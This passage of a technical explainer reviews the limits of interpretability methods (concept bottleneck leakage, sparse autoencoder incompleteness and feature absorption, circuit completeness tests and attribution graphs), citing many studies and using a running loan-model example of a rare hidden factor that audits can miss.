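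In experiments with 512 numbers per image, far fewer concepts were enough. Wang and Paschke drew 60 phrases at random from a dictionary and used them as the concepts for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 89.2%, compared with 90.9% and 91.2% for two established methods that choose relevant concepts, and 94.6% for a linear classifier without a bottleneck. By Yeh and colleagues' formula, with random guessing at 10%, the random phrases score 0.94 and the relevant ones 0.96. Relevance mattered more on 200 species of birds, where random phrases reached 52.2% and relevant ones 65.1%.

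Even if a model predicts accurately from a list of sensible concepts, that is therefore poor evidence that it uses their meanings. In one example, the strongest concepts for a picture of a cat included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

Wang and Paschke's own model arranges the classes in a tree and gives each branching point a small set of concepts, so an image sent down the animal branch is never scored on the vehicle concepts. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.6% with relevant concepts to 76.5% with random phrases. The tree limits leakage, but 76.5% is still far above the 10% expected from guessing.

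### A leakage score of nearly zero

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark from pictures of robots of two invented types, Glorps and Drents. Because they wrote the rule that determines a robot's type, they know which concepts matter. They compared a standard bottleneck with three variants. CEM represents each concept with a longer list of numbers, ProbCBM uses a probability distribution for each concept, and ECBM trains concept detection and label prediction together.

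The researchers used two published measures of leakage. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the label, compared with the concept's true value. Inter-concept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other.

They also ran a more direct test, in which they rounded a model's concept scores to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change the model's answer for any concept, so a model that uses only those answers should lose no accuracy. The last column gives the change in accuracy on the robots whose scores they rounded.

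| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Change in accuracy with own rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

ECBM looks almost perfect by the leakage measures because the information bypasses its concept scores. It predicts the label directly from the image, and switches to its concepts only when someone corrects one of them. The premise about paths therefore fails, which cannot be detected by measuring what the scores contain. The standard model's scores contain some extra information, but its label predictor learned from true yes/no labels and does not use it. The leakage figures come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little, but the reason for ECBM's low leakage does not depend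 on the run.

Leakage also failed to make up for a missing concept. In this experiment, the concept list covered only six of the robots' ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had feet of the other four kinds. A separate classifier could use the CEM's internal numbers to tell, with 99% accuracy, whether those feet were pointed or flat, but the label predictor had never learned to use that information in that form.

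A model with automatically labelled concepts was 84.8% accurate on real photographs of 25 bird species. When the researchers corrected every concept to its true value, accuracy fell to 44.5%. The model's predictions evidently depended on something other than whether the named concepts were present.

### The case for letting some information through

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of eliminating it. If a dataset of animals has no label for scales, for example, a model that passes on only the labelled concepts cannot reliably recognise reptiles, however well it learns. Real concept lists nearly always have such gaps, so a useful model needs some way to pass on the missing information.

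In this account, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* means that the additional parts of the representation contain the information about the label that is in the input but missing from the concepts. *Localisation* means that the information about each concept stays in the part that changes when a user corrects that concept. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga trains models to predict the label well when every listed concept has its true value.

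One experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed scores was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a model whose label predictor had learned from true concept labels alone. The two models detected the concepts about equally well, and for each species, their label predictors shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts.

These are good reasons to prefer the leaky model for identifying birds, but they do not make its 22 concept scores a complete explanation, and Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial. The defence is that a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either if its concepts are incomplete. That is true of explaining the *task*, since nobody can explain what makes an animal a reptile without mentioning scales. But a model that has no information about scales does not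 take them into account, so an explanation of the *model* can leave them out and still be complete. Its concept scores will show why it misclassifies reptiles.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed that benign leakage can harm users who correct concepts. They proved that a model can satisfy localisation exactly and come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, yet correcting a concept can still increase its expected error by any amount. This can happen because the unnamed part stays fixed during the correction, and the label predictor may use it differently once the concept changes. The theorem shows only that such models exist. In their experiments, though, incomplete concept lists were associated with more harm from corrections, and training on fully corrected concepts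 did not reliably prevent harm when users corrected only some of them.

The leaky loan model shows how a correction can go wrong. A loan officer might confirm that the refused applicant with two scores of 0.91 has sufficient income and a good record, as the model had already correctly predicted, and set both scores to 1. The label predictor treats scores above 0.94 as "unflagged" and "daytime", so the refusal becomes an approval.

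### What a hard bottleneck guarantees

With hard scores, the label predictor receives only k yes/no values, so at most k bits can pass. The label cannot change unless at least one of these values changes. By the earlier definition, the k values are therefore a complete explanation of the label predictor, with no error and no restriction on inputs. If k is 2, a table with four rows describes its whole behaviour.

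*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the hard values as the reference point for measuring leakage. It defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the remaining uncertainty, c is the hard values and ĉ the soft ones. A hard bottleneck has zero leakage in this sense by construction, because its label predictor never receives ĉ.

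How much accuracy a hard model loses depends on how much its concepts leave out. In Almudévar and colleagues' tests, the hard model lost about one or two percentage points on birds and animals, and about 70 or more on the two datasets whose concepts contained little information about the label. A hard version of the loan model whose concepts were income and repayment record would approve everyone with sufficient income. It would disagree with the original on one application in 20,000, and its label predictor could not apply the PT clause.

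The guarantee does not extend to the detector, which is still an opaque network with access to the whole application. It could output "insufficient income" whenever a high earner applies at night from a flagged postcode, which would restore the PT clause. Joint training would reward this, because each false output about income makes the decision match the data. Independent training removes that reward but does not prove that the detector ignores the postcode. A detector with this flaw would still be 99.995% accurate, and an auditor who compared its outputs with applicants' real incomes would need about 60,000 applications for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these errors.

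## Sparse dictionaries and what their reconstructions leave out

A concept bottleneck can only name concepts that its designers thought of in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find concepts nobody was looking for because it learns them from the activations of an existing network. It learns a dictionary of thousands or millions of *features* and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. The dictionary can leave out factors even when the rebuilt activations match the originals almost perfectly. A close match therefore doesn't establish that the dictionary lists every concept the network represents, as some researchers hoped a large enough one would.

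### Superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, every token has its own activation, a list of usually hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each number tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, so reading them one at a time reveals little.

The *superposition hypothesis* holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and uses more directions than the space has dimensions. These directions cannot all be at right angles, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number that are almost at right angles. Such directions interfere only slightly, as long as few concepts are present at once.

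*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a network stores three factors, a, b and c, in two numbers, a and b − c. The second number is positive if only b is present and negative if only c is present, so the network can tell them apart even though they share a number. If both are present, they partly cancel, and the second number no longer shows how strong either one is.

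### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network with two layers. The first layer, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a value for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The second layer, the decoder, stores a direction dᵢ for each feature, and these directions make up the dictionary. To rebuild the activation, the decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds the results to a constant d₀:

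x̂ = d₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

If every direction has length 1, training minimises the average over many tokens of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty that pushes most feature values to zero. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature values for each token. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and describe what those texts have in common.

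The usual measure of quality is variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always returns the average activation scores 0.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's production models. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the model's middle layer. Each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, with an average of fewer than 300 active features per token. Many features matched recognisable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code.

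Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) write in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a final list of features would have to be unique, so that no other list served equally well, complete, with no necessary feature missing, and atomic, so that no feature could be divided further.

### Why 99.9% can leave out a strong factor

Suppose the total variance of the activations is 100, so that an activation typically lies about 10 units from the average. Suppose also that a factor adds 10 units in its own direction on one token in 10,000, which is how often the PT clause applies in the loan model. Leaving the factor out causes a squared error of 10² = 100 on those tokens, which averages to 0.01 over all tokens, or 0.01% of the variance.

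A dictionary that explains 99.9% of the variance could therefore omit ten such factors, and one that explains 65% could omit 3,500. Each of these factors, on the tokens where it is present, moves the activation as far as everything else combined usually does.

Training also favours common factors when the dictionary has few places. A factor that adds only 1 unit on one token in 50 accounts for 0.02 of the variance, twice as much as the strong, rare one. If the dictionary has one place left, giving it to the weak, common factor reduces the error more.

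Variance also doesn't measure how much a factor affects the output. A network could store PT at a hundredth of the strength and give it a hundred times the weight in a later layer. The penalty on the loan score would still be three points, but the factor's share of the variance would be 10,000 times smaller. Researchers can account for these weights by putting the rebuilt activations back into the model and measuring how much its predictions get worse. But if they average the result over ordinary text, a rare factor still barely changes it.

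Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations built from known features. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The most common features occurred in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four leading SAE designs, with one dictionary entry per true feature, each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

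Rarity was not the only reason features were missed. When every true feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but a variant called BatchTopK recovered three of 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a batch of samples rather than in each sample, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this looser limit lets training settle on a different set of directions.

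### London boroughs and the frequency of concepts

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so one way to test a dictionary is to ask the model what it knows and check for matching features. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

They then studied chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt and took the five most active features. Claude described these features, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

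The more often a concept occurred in the training text, the more likely a dictionary was to have a feature for it. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts, and the results for all three sizes followed roughly the same curve. A dictionary with N working features had an even chance of including a concept that occurred slightly less than once in N tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working features to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

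Features added to a dictionary may not work. In the 34-million-feature dictionary, about 65% were "dead", meaning they did not activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working features. The amount of text needed to train a dictionary probably also grows in proportion to the number of features it learns.

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The borough figure therefore measures how many boroughs have their own feature. The model's information about the other 40% may be spread over several features, but someone searching the list of features for one of those boroughs would not find it.

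### The dark matter of sparse autoencoders

The reconstruction error, x − x̂, contains whatever a dictionary misses. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies this error in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations.

They first asked how much of the error they could predict from the activation with a linear formula. If a dictionary simply lacks some directions, the error should consist mostly of the activation's components along those directions, and a linear formula can extract them. They fitted a matrix B so that Bx was as close as possible to the error, which splits the activation into three parts:

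x = reconstruction + linear error (Bx) + nonlinear error (the rest).

The linear part accounted for 15–72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary. The error's size was easier to predict than its direction. A linear formula explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. An auditor could therefore often tell where a dictionary leaves a lot out without knowing what is missing, much as GRAIL's remainder measures only how much its named features fail to explain.

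The next step was to see what happens as dictionaries grow. At a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features per token, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant while the total error shrank. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the total and divided the unexplained variance into:

- *absent features*, the part that the curve predicts larger dictionaries would remove
- *remaining linear error*, which a linear formula can predict but which the curve predicts would persist
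- *nonlinear error*, which stays at about the same level whatever the dictionary's size.

The curve levels off above zero, and even above the nonlinear error. If the trend continues, no dictionary of this kind, however large, will reproduce the activations exactly. But this is an extrapolation, and the nonlinear error shrank somewhat at some other layers.

Further tests suggest that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind. The researchers trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Finding better feature values for the existing dictionary reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

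Nonlinear error affects the model's predictions. Restoring either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error to the model's activations improved its predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part. People who build circuits from dictionary features therefore often keep the error as a separate item, which preserves the model's output but does not explain it.

### A "starts with S" feature that ignores "short"

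A dictionary can also list a factor but fail to show it when it is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature in a published dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". As a detector of such words, it had an F1 score of 0.81. A perfect detector scores 1, and both misses and false alarms lower the score.

The feature for words starting with S failed to activate on some of them, including "short", even though the model could spell it. A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" feature strongly affected the model's answer about the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

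This is *absorption*, and it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, and the word "short" adds one unit of each. Two separate features would reconstruct this perfectly with values of 1 and 1, at a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing diagonally between them would also reconstruct it perfectly, but with a value of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. In a simulation with four true features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them could occur only together with another.

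The PT clause has this structure. A network that computes the loan score might have one direction for "flagged postcode" and another for "flagged postcode at night". Every application with the second also has the first, so a dictionary could represent the postcode as part of the combined feature and leave the "flagged postcode" feature inactive at night. An auditor who checked that feature for a refused night-time applicant would see a zero and might conclude that the postcode played no part, even though the postcode counts only in night-time applications.

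*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, describes a typical case of absorption as a feature that is active on 95% of the words starting with S but misses an arbitrary 5%. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, so adding features to cover rare concepts can make it worse.

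*Splitting* is usually less misleading. One dictionary had separate features for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lowercase l, and both were easy to recognise. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and 11 in the largest, so the number of features is a poor guide to the number of factors. Splitting can also remove a factor from a list that keeps only the features with the largest average effects. If 11 features divide a factor's uses equally, each has only an eleventh of the factor's average effect, and all of them may fall below the cut-off.

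### Different dictionaries for the same network

Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They counted two features as similar if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were not similar to any feature in the smallest.

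Many of the larger dictionary's unmatched features captured information that the smaller one missed. For instance, only the larger dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure". Where that feature was active, the smaller dictionary's average squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding such unmatched features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, which shows that it was incomplete. The same method cannot show that the largest dictionary is complete, since there is no larger one to compare it with.

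Larger dictionaries also tend to combine concepts. A dictionary that represents three colours and three shapes separately needs six features, and an image of a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features could have one for each combination, so the same image would activate only the "blue square" feature, which is sparser.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It divided the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. These divisions are partial, since the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, but they are still evidence that the original features are not atomic.

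A sparse dictionary's features depend even on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that they shared only 30% of their features. If each dictionary contained every true feature, those features would all be among the shared ones, so there could be at most about 39,000. If there are more, at least one dictionary is incomplete.

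The share of features that reappear when a dictionary is retrained with a different seed depends heavily on the settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries with three seeds on Pythia-70m, a small research model. With 64 active features per token, 64% of the features reappeared with both other seeds, compared with 56% at 128 active features and 3% at 256. Allowing more active features generally raises the variance explained, so a dictionary that reconstructs better can have less reproducible features.

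Features that fail to reappear when a dictionary is retrained are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that a feature had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Together, the unstable features from each run covered much the same region of the activation space. The runs seem to divide this region into features in different ways.

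Removing unstable features had little effect on reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. But both measures are averages, and the unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The result shows that unstable features matter little on typical text, but one could still represent a dormant factor. Stability is not evidence of completeness either, because dictionaries trained on the same text may all miss the same rare factors.

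### Factors that are not single directions

An SAE describes an activation as a sum of separate directions, but a network can also store information as a shape, such as a circle. Earlier work cited by Engels and colleagues found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. Leask and colleagues mention that in GPT-2, the combined output of one group of dictionary features traces a cycle through the days of the week.

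Suppose a lender's network stored the time of day as a point on a circle, like the hand of a 24-hour clock. A dictionary could represent it with 24 directions, 15 degrees apart, and activate whichever was nearest. The nearest direction would never be more than 7.5 degrees off, and over a whole day the dictionary would explain 99.4% of the circle's variance. But an auditor would see 24 unrelated features for different hours, with nothing to show that the network treats time as one quantity in which 23:00 is close to midnight.

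### When an SAE can recover the true features

Cui and colleagues worked out mathematically when an SAE's feature values match the true ones. They assume that the superposition hypothesis is correct, that each true feature is present independently with the same probability, and that the encoder and decoder use the same directions.

In their example with three factors stored in two numbers, a and b − c, let a = 0.5, b = 1.0 and c = 0.8. The activation is then (0.5, 0.2). An SAE that has correctly learned all three directions outputs a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0. These values rebuild the activation exactly, so the reconstruction error is zero and does not reveal that b and c are wrong. But c is a hidden factor for this input, since raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 would change the activation to (0.5, 0.1). The explanation is therefore incomplete even though the dictionary is complete and the reconstruction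 is perfect.

Cui and colleagues prove that an optimal SAE recovers all the features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every token contains at most one feature. Under slightly stricter conditions, this solution is also unique. Tokens in real language models seem far from that limit, since the dictionaries described above activate dozens or hundreds of features at a time. However, the example is extreme because b and c point in exactly opposite directions, and almost perpendicular directions interfere much less.

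*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves a more permissive result for networks trained to classify inputs. If at most k true features are present at once, and any 2k feature directions are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), only one set of k or fewer features can produce a given activation. If two different sets gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k directions equal to zero, which independence rules out. With 64 features present, every group of 128 directions must be independent, which is possible in a space with 768 dimensions. The example with b − c fails the condition even for k = 1, because its second and third directions are opposites.

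This theorem shows that a unique answer exists, but an SAE still has to find it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that researchers know little about whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet such conditions. It also argues that the usual encoder, which does little more than one multiplication per feature, is too simple to compute the right feature values even when the dictionary is correct.

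### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also checked whether the standard tests can tell a trained dictionary from a largely random one. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. The table compares typical scores.

| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting when a feature is active from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
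| Accuracy of detecting a concept, such as sentiment, from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If a largely random dictionary scores almost as well, a high score is weak evidence that the features are the network's own. One explanation for the third row is that among tens of thousands of random features, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

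The directions in the most successful constrained version were only partly random, though. Each could move until its cosine with its starting direction fell to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. When the directions could not move at all, the variance explained fell to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests and do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing.

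### Specialised dictionaries and smaller aims

Someone looking for a rare concept can train a dictionary on text where it is more common. If the factor that occurred on one token in 10,000 occurs on one in 100 of the selected tokens, its share of the variance rises from 0.01% to about 1%. For the loan model, an auditor could train a dictionary only on night-time applications, one in ten of which the PT clause applies to. But the auditor would first have to suspect that the time of day mattered, so a specialised dictionary is better for investigating a suspicion than for ruling out factors nobody has thought of.

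Better designs may solve some of the other problems. Cui and colleagues give less weight to the parts of an activation in which more concepts overlap, and report more interpretable features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lets a dictionary entry cover several dimensions instead of one, which would suit a circle better. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a separate channel for information that is not sparse.

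Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the ones most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and was more stable. But because unstable features tend to be rarer, selecting for stability could also discard features for rare factors.

Many uses of a dictionary don't require a complete list of features. One good feature can be enough to show that a model uses a particular factor. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than an exhaustive inventory.

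Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mistakes in Python, C and Scheme code but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When they set it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the mistake. This is good evidence that the feature represents errors in code and affects the model's output. They did not establish that the feature covers every kind of error, and they suspect that the model has many other features for errors.

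## Circuits and replacement models

A dictionary can show that a model's features for Dallas and Austin are both active, but not whether one led to the other. To explain how a model computes an output, researchers look for a *circuit*, a subset of the model's parts and connections that produces one behaviour. A circuit is complete if the rest of the model plays no part in that behaviour. Researchers test this by switching parts off.

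### Ablation and patching

*Ablation* replaces the activations of one part of a model with uninformative values. Zero ablation sets them to 0, and mean ablation sets them to their average over a reference set of inputs. *Patching* replaces the part's activations with those from a run on a different input. To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still shows the behaviour.

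As in deletion tests, the choice of replacement can determine the result. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives the example of a part that outputs the same non-zero value for every input in the task. If a circuit omits this part, zero ablation removes a constant that later parts rely on, so the circuit scores poorly, while patching puts the constant back and the circuit scores well. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways such experiments vary and finds that the scores of published circuits depend heavily on them.

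### The names circuit in GPT-2 Small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 Small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the proposed circuit contains 26 of them. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from it, and *name mover* heads copy the remaining name to the output.

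The researchers measured performance by the average gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. The gap was 3.56 for the full model, and the circuit alone produced a gap 87% as large.

They then ablated all the name movers and expected the model to fail, but F fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers added eight of these *backup name movers* to the circuit. The small drop undermines the simplest test of whether a part matters, which is to remove it and see if the output changes, because the model normally relies on the name movers. The backups are also easy to miss, because most of their effect appears only once the name movers are gone.

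### Removing the same parts from the circuit and the model

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter criterion. Let M be the full model, C the circuit and K any subset of the circuit's parts. The circuit is complete, in their sense, if

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every K. The circuit and the model must respond alike when both lose the same parts.

In the earlier example, a lender approves anyone with a good record at either of two credit bureaus. Suppose a proposed circuit contains only the part of the lender's network that checks the first bureau. The circuit gives the right answer for applicants with two good records. But removing that part (K) from both the circuit and the full network shows that the circuit omits the second check, because the circuit can then approve no one, while the network still approves these applicants through the second bureau.

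A close match to the model's behaviour can hide such gaps. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads. Its F was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's F differed from the model's by 0.46. But when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads from both the smaller circuit and the full model, the full model did much better.

Trying every K is impractical because a circuit with 26 parts has about 67 million subsets, and each extra part doubles that number. Each subset also requires averages over many sentences for both the circuit and the model. Wang and colleagues instead tried random subsets, whole groups of heads, and a search that built up K one part at a time to make the difference as large as possible. The 26-head circuit appeared complete in the first two tests. With the third, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of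 the model's original performance, so the circuit fails the criterion.

Patching in two directions can find some backups with less computation. *Noising* starts from a normal run and corrupts one part, while *denoising* starts from a corrupted run and restores one part. With two interchangeable credit records, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one is enough for approval, so only denoising finds them. Only noising works for the PT clause, which needs both conditions. Both methods miss some combinations. Suppose approval requires sufficient income and a good record at either bureau, and that all three are good in the normal run and bad in the corrupted one. Corrupting the first record changes nothing because the second is still good, and restoring it changes nothing because income is still insufficient.

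### The PT clause passes the criterion

Even testing every K would not reveal a dormant factor. Suppose a network computes the loan score, s = 2I + R − 3PT, with one part for each term, and a proposed circuit contains only the parts for income and repayment record. Ablation sets a part's output to 0, and F is the average score. The circuit has only four subsets K, including the empty one, so anyone can test them all. The difference is 0.0003 for each subset, because the missing part lowers the network's average score by 0.0003 whatever else is removed. The criterion detects parts that compensate when others fail, but it does not involve a search for unusual inputs.

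The names circuit has similar limits. The researchers tested it on sentences from 15 templates and considered only attention heads as possible parts of it. In those tests, they did not ablate the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. In a separate check, ablating all the MLP layers after the first made the model unable to do the task.

Knowing the circuit did help them predict a failure. Because the model relies on detecting repeated names, they added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. But they could not fully explain what happened inside the model, because some heads now attended to the second "Mary", which the original sentences did not contain.

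### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method developed at Anthropic that builds circuits from learned features instead of attention heads. It explains one output for one prompt, in five steps:

1. **Train a transcoder.** An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, whereas a *transcoder* predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, also using a few features from a large dictionary. In the cross-layer version, each feature can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones.
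2. **Build a replacement model.** This is the original model with the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLP outputs. In tests on an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time.
3. **Correct it for the prompt.** The researchers copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed. They also fix the factors the model uses to rescale its activations. Then they add an *error* to each prediction, equal to the true MLP output minus the predicted one. The corrected model's output now matches the original's exactly.
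4. **Draw the graph.** The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. Because attention is fixed, the effect of one feature on another is its activation times a fixed weight, and a feature's incoming effects add up to its total input.
5. **Prune it.** The researchers remove the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%.

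Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. Both ignore the signs of the connections and scale them so that each node's incoming connections add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its connections, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. The first score is

replacement score = influence of tokens / (influence of tokens + influence of errors).

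For the second, let uₜ be the influence of node t on the output, counting the output itself as 1, and let eₜ be the share of t's input that comes from errors. Summing over all nodes that have inputs,

completeness score = Σ uₜ(1 − eₜ) / Σ uₜ.

Suppose a token activates one feature, which activates a second, which produces the output, and errors supply 20% of the input at each of the three steps. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is only 0.8³, or about 0.51, because it counts only paths to the output that start at a token rather than an error.

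For a prompt that the research model completed with "telephone", the graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports similar averages of about 0.83 and 0.53 for two circuits about capital cities. Pruning lowers the scores. A graph for an acronym scored 0.87 for completeness with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

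### What error nodes and fixed attention leave unexplained

The corrected model's exact output is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because the output would be exact even if the transcoder predicted zero everywhere. The errors would then equal the full MLP outputs. An error node has no incoming connections and no interpretation, so it works like the remainder in GRAIL, which made the attributions add up without identifying what they measured. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal.

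The scores do at least measure this gap for a given prompt. If a transcoder for the loan model had no feature for the PT clause, the error for the night-time applicant from the flagged postcode would be −3. That is as large as the contributions of income and repayment record together, so both scores would be 0.5. In the daytime the error, like GRAIL's remainder, would be 0, and both scores would be a perfect 1.

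Fixed attention causes a different kind of omission, which the scores do not count. The graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer to the "B" beside the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

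The graphs also leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and the names of well-known people suppress them. These features are inactive in a question about Michael Jordan, although the model might have declined to answer if they had been active. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

### Useful graphs for a quarter of prompts

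Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and report "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough estimate of how often the graphs were useful, not how often they were complete. They write that even in the successful cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

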